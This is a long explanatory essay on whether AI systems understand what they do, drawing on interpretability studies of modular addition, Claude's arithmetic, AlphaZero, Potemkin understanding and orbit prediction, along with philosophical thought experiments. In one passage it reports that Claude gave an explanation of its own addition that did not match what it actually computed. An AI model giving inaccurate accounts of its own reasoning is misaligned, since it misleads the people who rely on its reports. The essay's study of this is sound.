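On an ordinary clock, the correct answer to 8 + 7 is 3, which would get a score of cos 0° = 1. The answer 4 is 30 degrees away and would get 0.87, while 9 is on the opposite side and would get −1. On a clock with 113 hours, the best wrong answer would get 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network avoids this near-tie by using five circles. The numbers are in a different order on each, so an answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far away on another. When the network adds up the five scores, the right answer has clearly the highest total.

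*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line. A circle suits the task better because it wraps around. A person asked to add 80 and 70 on the 113-hour clock would probably get 150 and then subtract 113. The network's method gives the same answer, 37, without calculating 150.

Nanda and colleagues had unusually good evidence that the network used this method. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the parts of its calculation that belonged to the five circles, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent of the possible circular patterns.

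They also found that the network had changed its method during training. At first it memorised the sums it had seen and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. The circular method had already been developing gradually alongside the memorised answers, which accuracy alone would not have shown. The jump in accuracy came while training was removing those answers.

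### One method or two

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported that similar networks can learn a different method from the same data. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which is usually inside the circle.

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7, 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 all equal 3. The points halfway between 8 and 7 and between 10 and 5 are both in the direction of 7.5, and the point halfway between 1 and 2 is in the opposite direction, so all three are on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so a network can find the answer by identifying which line the halfway point is on.

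The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the one between 2 and 8, though the answers are 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one will be closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 33 per cent of the sums right, compared with 91 per cent with three circles.

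Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza depended on details of its design, such as its width and how strongly it used attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text. This seemed to show that even on a tiny task, systems trained with the same objective and data can learn different solutions.

Later work has challenged this. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the networks from the 2023 study and looked at whole groups of neurons instead of individual ones. The supposed Clock network formed the same disc of halfway points as the Pizza network. They concluded that both use the same algorithm and that the Clock, as the 2023 study described it, doesn't arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural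 Networks* (2025) also argues that the two kinds of network differ in their details but share one abstract method.

The question isn't quite settled. Zhong and colleagues measured how much a network's score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, and found values of 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values of 0.976 to 0.990 for its own networks, far from the Pizza network's. It also shows that a good fit isn't enough to identify a method, because mathematical patterns suited to the Clock account for 81 per cent of the variation in artificial data that follow the Pizza, and the reverse is also true.

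Multiplication calls for similar caution. When researchers analysed networks that multiply on a clock, the results looked so disorderly that the networks seemed to use a different method altogether. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the disorder came from the mathematical tool, which was designed for addition. Analysis with the right tool shows that the networks convert multiplication into addition. We can do the same on a 7-hour clock, where each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 7, by writing numbers as powers of 3. 2 is 3², because 9 leaves a remainder of 2, and 6 is 3³, because 27 leaves a remainder of 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 243 and leaves a remainder of 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves 5.

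So two mechanisms can look different because researchers have described them in too much detail or in the wrong terms. Polger and Shapiro raised the same problem for brains with their corkscrew example. Before we count the kinds of solution, we have to decide which differences matter, and that is hard even when the network only does addition.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, so their methods are harder to trace. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* found that some parts of the network mainly estimate how large the answer is, while others compute properties that repeat as numbers increase, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

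Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds numbers such as 36 and 59 along parallel paths rather than column by column. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is around 92. Another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

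Most people have also memorised that 6 plus 9 is 15, and someone doing a quick check might estimate the total and look at the last digit. But most people don't normally add by combining a rough estimate with a last digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. People can also be wrong about their own behavior. Clever Hans's questioners didn't notice the cues they gave him.

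This limits what we can learn from the ConceptARC rules. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. But the schoolbook method also matches the answer 95, and the model that gave that answer didn't use it. A match is better evidence when the answer is wrong, because a mistaken rule and the exact mistaken grid that follows from it probably have a common source. The ConceptARC models also reasoned in text before answering, so they may have worked out their rules before drawing the grids.

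A mechanism found in one task may play no role in others, so the researchers checked whether the model used this one elsewhere. The part of the network that responds to "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model read a table of astronomical measurements and had to predict when one would end. That measurement had begun at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The same part was active when the model predicted the publication year of an article in volume 36 of a journal, a year equal to 36 plus the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore used the same arithmetic in very different settings, including some with no written sum.

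Other experiments on the same model found steps that a person might well take. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the network, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that the model used the intermediate step rather than recalling the answer as a single memorised fact. In another test, the model had to write a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it". It represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Training to predict the next word had evidently produced some ability to plan further ahead.

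These findings come from an older model and very short tasks. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's calculation, some of what it shows may be a product of the tools, and a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work to analyse. The most reliable findings come from experiments in which researchers changed something inside the model, because these show that a step affected the answer, though not that it was the only way the model could reach that answer.

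### Patterns that people can't see

Someone can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that it looks the same to us, but an image-recognition network that labelled the original correctly will confidently classify the altered version as a cat. Many people have concluded that such networks never really recognised dogs and had only learned a trick that usually gives the right label.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They suspected that the tiny changes add patterns that really are typical of cats in photographs, but that people can't see. Their main experiment had four steps:

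1. They took the photographs in a training set and altered each one until a trained network put it in a different category. A dog that the network now classified as a cat still looked like a dog.
2. They changed the label to match the network's mistake, so the picture of the dog was now labelled "cat".
3. They trained a new network on these pictures alone. To a person, every label in the set would have looked wrong.
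4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified about 44 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly even in the strictest version, in which the visible shapes consistently pointed to a wrong category. Random guessing among the ten categories would be right 10 per cent of the time. If the alterations were meaningless, the network should have learned nothing useful about real cats, so it must have learned from patterns that people don't notice, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

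On this account, the original network reached its correct answers by using real information that our eyes don't pick up, much as a bird may tell two flowers apart by ultraviolet markings. Its error on an altered picture seems absurd to us because we see only the part that hasn't changed.

But the comparison with birds assumes that the patterns the network uses are features of the animals in the photographs. An ultraviolet marking is part of the flower, but a faint pattern of pixels may come from the cameras, the file compression or the kinds of picture people chose for the collection. Such patterns would help the network classify other photographs from the same source but would be useless for recognizing a cat in the garden. The network would then resemble Clever Hans, the horse that answered questions by reading real cues that people hadn't noticed, and that failed when the questioner left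 the room.

The experiment rules out the idea that the altered images succeed only by exploiting meaningless quirks of one network. It doesn't show how much of what networks learn is about cats and how much is about collections of photographs. To find out, researchers would need to test whether the patterns still help with pictures from quite different sources.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

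A language model that uses a human method may have learned it from human writing. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a clearer case because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It became much stronger than any human player.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many close matches between human chess concepts and the representations that developed in AlphaZero's network. An earlier version of the paper, cited by Nanda and colleagues, found that most of these matches developed quite early in training and that AlphaZero also rediscovered human opening theory. This is good evidence of convergence, at least within chess, where human players and AlphaZero have the same rules and aim.

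*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people didn't have. When considering a move, the program explores many ways the game could continue. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for patterns in the network that were consistently stronger in the preferred one. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

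They then kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions but could learn to do so from examples. The first condition removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed concepts that matched human games at least as well as they matched AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

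| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance slightly weakened the protection around the opponent's king. Several moves later, this weakness made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

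Human players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination seemed new. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn general principles about what matters in a position, such as keeping valuable pieces and protecting the king, and that AlphaZero isn't bound by them. Its knowledge of chess would then differ from ours mostly in which considerations take priority, a smaller difference than the phrase "alien intelligence" suggests.

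Grandmasters did not learn every concept easily. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept in which AlphaZero accepts being a pawn down in return for space. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle of this kind before the training, but rejected the right move in another afterwards because the opponent could keep the extra material. In other puzzles, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else.

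The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts. The participants might have improved because they had learned to expect surprising moves, or because the second set of puzzles was easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. The researchers also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, which made it more likely that people could learn them too. If AlphaZero has knowledge that no person could learn, this method would probably have filtered it out.

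## Whether answers reached in unfamiliar ways show understanding

Grandmasters learned something about chess from AlphaZero, but that doesn't prove that AlphaZero understands chess. Critics make the same point about trained machines in general. They say that calling a machine another kind of intelligence assumes that it understands something, when a system that understands nothing could also get good results by strange methods.

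### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that gives good answers without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Each time a questioner types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could pass an hour-long Turing test just by searching a list. Block argued that any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

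Nobody could build a machine that looks up its replies in a list of every sensible conversation. If a questioner had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, the list would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Tim Maudlin, who used a similar look-up table in his 2026 comments on Daily Nous, thinks its size doesn't matter. He argues that once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the right answers, how large it has to be is an open question, and that language models have shown it can be much smaller than the universe.

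That last remark assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The example does refute definitions of intelligence based on behaviour alone, unless, like Legg and Hutter, one is willing to call the table intelligent. But the table's size still matters as evidence, because no machine can store an answer to everything. A machine that copes with an unlimited range of new questions must therefore be working out at least some of its answers.

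### When a machine's origin counts as evidence

Maudlin also argues that we should consider where a system came from. A quick look is usually enough to tell us that fruit in a shop grew on a plant. It would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit, even if the fruit in front of us looked the same. This is why he says, as noted earlier, that the same behaviour would be better evidence of intelligence in an evolved alien than in a computer.

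We can put his argument in terms of Bayes' rule:

odds that a system understands, given its answers = odds beforehand × P(answers | it understands) / P(answers | it doesn't).

Identical answers can be strong evidence of understanding in an alien and weak evidence in a chatbot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start with even odds that each understands, and that a system that understands has a 90 per cent chance of answering well. If an alien without understanding would have only a 1 per cent chance, good answers raise the odds that it understands to 90 to 1. A chatbot without understanding might have a 30 per cent chance, because it has learned from a vast number of human answers, so the same answers raise the odds only to 3 to 1.

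Chen and colleagues think critics of AI apply a double standard. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they say we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and on much weaker evidence than language models now provide.

However, we already apply Maudlin's rule to people. If a student has seen the exam paper in advance, we learn little from a perfect score about what the student knows, and nobody thinks it unfair to say so. With both people and machines, we are asking how likely the answers were without understanding. Origin matters only because it affects that probability. It is a good reason for doubt when a model answers a question that appears many times in its training data, but a much weaker one when the model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, because there was no answer to copy.

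Vannacci thinks that a known mechanism, "statistical optimization of token prediction" (a token is a word or part of a word), already explains what language models do, and that we have no such rival explanation for people. But that mechanism is how training adjusts a network, not what the adjusted network does. The network that learned to add on a clock first memorised its sums and later calculated them, though its training objective never changed.

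Another commenter asked Maudlin whether he would ever call a system intelligent because of its output alone, if it worked very differently from a person. He said he wouldn't. He thinks we should attribute intelligence to others when we have good reason to believe that they produce their answers in "appropriately similar ways" to us. How this standard applies to machines depends on how similar the ways must be. If the steps have to match human ones, he has ruled out other kinds of intelligence by definition. If a system only has to work out its answers from some grasp of the subject, we have to find out what goes on inside it, and its origin is only a rough guide to that.

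### The octopus on the cable

Other critics think a system can't learn what words mean from text, however well it performs. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), using a thought experiment about an octopus.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus gets by with praise, though it has no idea what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to use them in defence, but the octopus can't give a useful answer.

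Bender and Koller distinguish the form of language, such as marks or sounds, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, usually about something outside language. The octopus and a model trained only on text both receive only form. Bender and Koller argue that neither can learn meaning from form alone, and that the octopus's earlier replies made sense only because A could interpret them.

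The story has turned out to be a poor prediction of behaviour. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, partly because they have learned from far more text than two people's messages. But Bender and Koller could still say that the advice means something only to the person who reads it.

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, tries to prove a similar claim. He imagines two communities in worlds so different that they have no concepts in common. The communities could still, however unlikely it is, have the same number of concepts, use the same words for them and combine the words with the same probabilities. A model that learned from one community's texts would then fit the other's equally well. Nothing in the model would determine which community's concepts its words referred to, so Nissani concludes that the words have no meaning for the model.

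The main reply is that a word's meaning comes at least partly from its conceptual role, or how it connects with other words. Part of understanding "bachelor" is knowing how it relates to "man" and "unmarried", and text is full of such connections. On this view, Nissani's example is less damaging than it looks. For the two sets of texts to match, every statement about what bears eat, how fast they run and what to do when they attack would need a counterpart about something in the other world. The two worlds would have to share a very detailed structure, and a model could have learned that structure even if it couldn't identify which world its texts described.

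The reply is more convincing for some words than for others. The meaning of "prime number" may consist almost entirely of its connections with other words. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives the contrasting example of "tickle", since understanding it seems to require a link to a sensation. The paper also reports that 480 language researchers surveyed in 2022 were evenly split, with 51 per cent agreeing that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Many current models also learn from images, so an argument about text alone no longer covers them.

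### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities whose owners don't know what they are doing or why it works. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona. The two look similar, but only Gaudí had a plan and reasons for it. Dennett found the same idea in Darwin, who explained how natural selection can produce good designs without understanding them, and in Turing, who showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

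People often use Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" to dismiss machines, but he also held that comprehension comes in degrees and is made of competences. If so, a machine with enough of the right competences, connected in the right way, would comprehend something.

Mitchell and Krakauer divide the debate about language models into three questions:

1. Is it simply a mistake to speak of understanding in a system that connects words with one another but not with physical, social or mental experience?
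2. Or do these systems form something like the mental models that people rely on, and do larger systems form better ones?
3. If they don't, could their enormous stores of correlations still do everything that human understanding does, or even things that people can't do?

Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether, if correlations could do all this, we should call the result "a new, nonhuman form of understanding" rather than competence without comprehension. They mention AlphaZero and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They suggest that different kinds of understanding suit different problems, as species suit different environments. In their view, large statistical models do best where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge, while human understanding, which relies on compact models of cause and effect, does best where there is little.

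This is close to the first view, but it could make the word "understanding" useless. If every success by an unfamiliar method counts as a new kind of understanding, nothing can succeed without understanding. One of Mitchell and Krakauer's own examples shows why the label needs limits. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people on a test of choosing the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to give away the answers. When they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing, so it would be absurd to credit it with a nonhuman understanding of arguments.

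If understanding has to work in new cases, a system's success should survive changes that leave the subject the same, and BERT's didn't. Block's machine would pass this test for an hour, so we also need evidence that something inside the system connects different cases, and that altering it changes the system's answers. Neither test requires the system to work like a person. It also helps to predict where a supposed kind of understanding will fail, as McCoy and colleagues did with ciphers, because a kind of understanding that is compatible with any pattern of success and failure doesn't explain anything.

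### Concepts, states of the world and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz look for such connections inside networks. They divide understanding into three tiers.

The lowest tier is understanding of concepts, which connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the model processed mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and pictures of the bridge. Other bridges activated it only weakly. When researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influenced what the model wrote and wasn't just a by-product of the topic.

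This counts against Nissani, who says that current language models evidently have no set of concepts. He could reply that nothing connects the pattern with the real bridge, but that is harder to defend because pictures of the bridge activate it too. Some philosophers also require that the pattern have the function of representing the bridge, and they disagree about whether training can give it that function.

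The second tier is understanding of the state of the world, which connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as where the bridge is. Others change, and the best evidence of understanding those comes from Othello, a board game in which players trap lines of each other's discs and flip them to their own colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time. It still did so when the researchers removed from its training every game with one particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games.

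Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that they could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's activity with nearly perfect accuracy. The network recorded each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When researchers changed the network's record of a single disc, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it had computed the position and was using it.

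The highest tier is understanding of principles, which connects many facts under one rule. Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on the network that learned to add on a clock. One might object that a pocket calculator also has a method that works for every sum, and nobody thinks it understands addition. Their best reply is that the network found its method from examples, while the calculator was given one by engineers. But if what counts is the connections a system has now, it shouldn't matter where they came from. A language model such as Claude contrasts better with the calculator, because it uses the same arithmetic to add two numbers and to work out when a journal article appeared. Neither the calculator nor the clock network can connect its sums with anything else.

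Beckmann and Queloz find that language models differ from people mainly in how many mechanisms they use at once, a combination they call a "motley mix". When a Claude model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, one pathway raises the probability of sports in general, while another raises the probability of basketball in response to the name. Crude methods operate alongside good ones and sometimes determine the output. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough.

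Some models have a mechanism for judging whether an argument is valid, but a silly subject can override it. They are more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and edible fruits than one of the same form that calls apples "institutions". People are also influenced by whether a conclusion is believable. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice such a shortcut, overrule it and look for a few principles that cover many cases, while language models don't seem to have anything in overall control. This is plausible, but they support it more by appealing to scientific ideals than by comparing models with ordinary people, and most people don't look for unifying principles most of the time.

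If models do use a motley mix of good and crude mechanisms, a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model understood the question, because either kind of mechanism could have produced it. We should also expect models to use a concept well in one task and badly in another.

### Models that define a concept but misapply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They took the name from Potemkin villages, which were said to be only façades. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it recognises that the word doesn't rhyme.

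Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a teacher can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer all of them correctly. If a model can misunderstand in ways that people don't, it may answer the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept.

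The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being one. The table gives the error rates on these tasks when the model had defined the concept correctly. Its last column shows how often a model, in a separate conversation, disagreed with its own earlier attempt to produce an example or a non-example.

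| Model | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing | Disagreeing with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The published rates for the first and last columns are twice as high because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled them so that guessing would score 1. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, gives overall rates of 28, 20 and 20 per cent for the three tasks, each half the published figure. The paper describes doubling only the first task's rate.

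Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent as well as wrong. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not DeepSeek-R1, which made many mistakes even though its answers almost never contradicted each other. Answers from OpenAI's o3-mini were inconsistent only 1.5 per cent of the time. Both DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were trained to reason at length, and a model trained this way may have a consistent concept that differs from ours.

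However, o3-mini did badly on a second, automatic test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and marked their own answers. Its marks were wrong about a third of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o. The two consistency tests therefore rank these models in opposite orders, and it isn't clear that they measure the same thing.

The study also had no human comparison group. The forum post calls this unfortunate, but still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly and doubts that people would make errors 20 to 30 per cent of the time. The paper gives examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. But plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it, and some of the questions were matters of judgement. In the section on psychological biases, for example, models had to decide whether Reddit posts showed a particular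 bias, and experts hired by the researchers supplied the correct answers. We need to know how often other people would agree with those experts before we can say how unusual the models' mistakes are.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether harder keystones would solve the problem. A model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and it counted as understanding the concept only if it then got ten more questions right. The extra requirement helped only modestly. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time would meet it only about 60 per cent of the time.

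The models in the 2025 study are all old now, but *PotARCin*, described earlier, found a similar gap in newer models, at least on coloured-grid puzzles.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts well has also found the laws behind its predictions. In the history of astronomy, prediction came first. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained those paths by a force,

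F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to things that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as falling apples.

The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect in systems it hadn't seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet. A network that had found Newton's law should learn this easily, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

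Its predictions of force were poor. To find the law they implied, the researchers used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance made no difference. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

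The network may have failed because it couldn't work out the masses from the orbits, since a light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two correct forces from each system in the test, after which only the distance varied. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

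They found something similar when they trained networks to reconstruct Othello boards. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to keep track of just enough of the position to choose a legal move. This makes the evidence from Othello-GPT less impressive, because a record of the board that works for one task may not fully work for others. But the training was still useful. A network already trained on Othello moves learned to judge which player had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same kind of network trained from scratch.

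*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. It never formed an accurate map of space, so it couldn't measure distances, let alone forces.

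Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the positions and added small errors during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many earlier positions it could use:

| Positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network given 100 positions of the planet had in effect found Kepler's ellipses. The network given only two had to work from the planet's current motion, and quantities that matched Newton's forces appeared inside it. The first network predicted better because errors in single positions affected it less.

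A network that hasn't learned Newton's law may still have found real structure in its data. Kepler didn't have Newton's law either, but he still understood something about planets. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the progress from Kepler to Newton as typical of human understanding, which moves towards compact causal laws. Training a network only to predict orbits doesn't push it towards Newton's law, because ellipses work better for that task. This supports the first view's claim that the objective shapes what a system learns.

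The result with two positions is weaker evidence that networks can find Newton's law on their own. The researchers chose two because they knew that Newton's law needs only the current and previous positions, much as researchers who already knew about grid cells had chosen how to train their networks. The two-position study also showed only that the forces could be read from the network's activity, not that the network used them. Its data were simpler than those used by Vafa and colleagues.

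Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, though these models can state Newton's law. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to work that out. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

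Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that had learned Newton's law would cope with situations quite unlike its training, while one that had learned Kepler's ellipses would not. They didn't test this. One test would be to add a second star, because its pull would distort the ellipses but Newton's law would still apply.

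## Whether meaning depends on an evolutionary history

A pattern inside a language model can respond reliably to the Golden Gate Bridge without being about the bridge, just as smoke reliably accompanies fire without being a thought about fire. According to one theory, called teleosemantics, a state is about something only if selection or learning gave it the function of keeping track of that thing. If only natural selection could supply such functions, a chatbot's words would mean nothing except to the people who read them.

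### How a toad can be wrong

On a simpler theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example of why this fails. You glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper causes your "cat" state, so on the simpler theory that state represents cats or crumpled paper, and you are right. You could never be wrong, because anything that fooled you would become part of what the state represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

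Teleosemantics avoids the problem by using the biological idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because hearts spread through the population by pumping, and the noise made no difference to that spread. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we say it is failing.

The standard example is a toad or frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving:

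1. When something of this kind passes, a certain state occurs in the toad's brain and sets off the tongue.
2. Ancestral toads with this arrangement caught more insects and left more young.
3. Toads have the state today because of what it did for their ancestors, so its function is to occur when prey passes and to guide the tongue.
4. The state represents what it has the function of responding to.
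5. An animal with a certain kind of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand. The state has then occurred at the wrong time, so it misrepresents the hand.

The toad is wrong in the same sense that a diseased heart is failing, whether or not anyone interprets the toad's brain.

### What the toad's state represents

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two of the main teleosemanticists, disagree about whether a healthy toad makes a mistake when it snaps at a dark pellet.

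Millikan works out what a toad's perceptual state represents by looking at the part of the animal that uses the state. The system that controls the tongue helped ancestral toads only when there was food where they snapped, so for Millikan the state represents food, and a toad that snaps at a pellet is wrong about it. Neander looks at the part that produces the state. A toad's eyes and brain can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to nutrition. In Neander's view the state represents something small, dark and moving, so the toad has seen the pellet correctly even though it isn't food.

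Paul Pietroski invented a story to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation makes some of them sensitive to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the new state represents the absence of snorf, even in a kimu that has never seen one and would walk into a group of them to reach something red. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the state represents red, which fits the animal's behaviour better. But Neander's theory covers only perception, and it is hard to extend to thoughts about tomorrow, because future events can't cause present thoughts.

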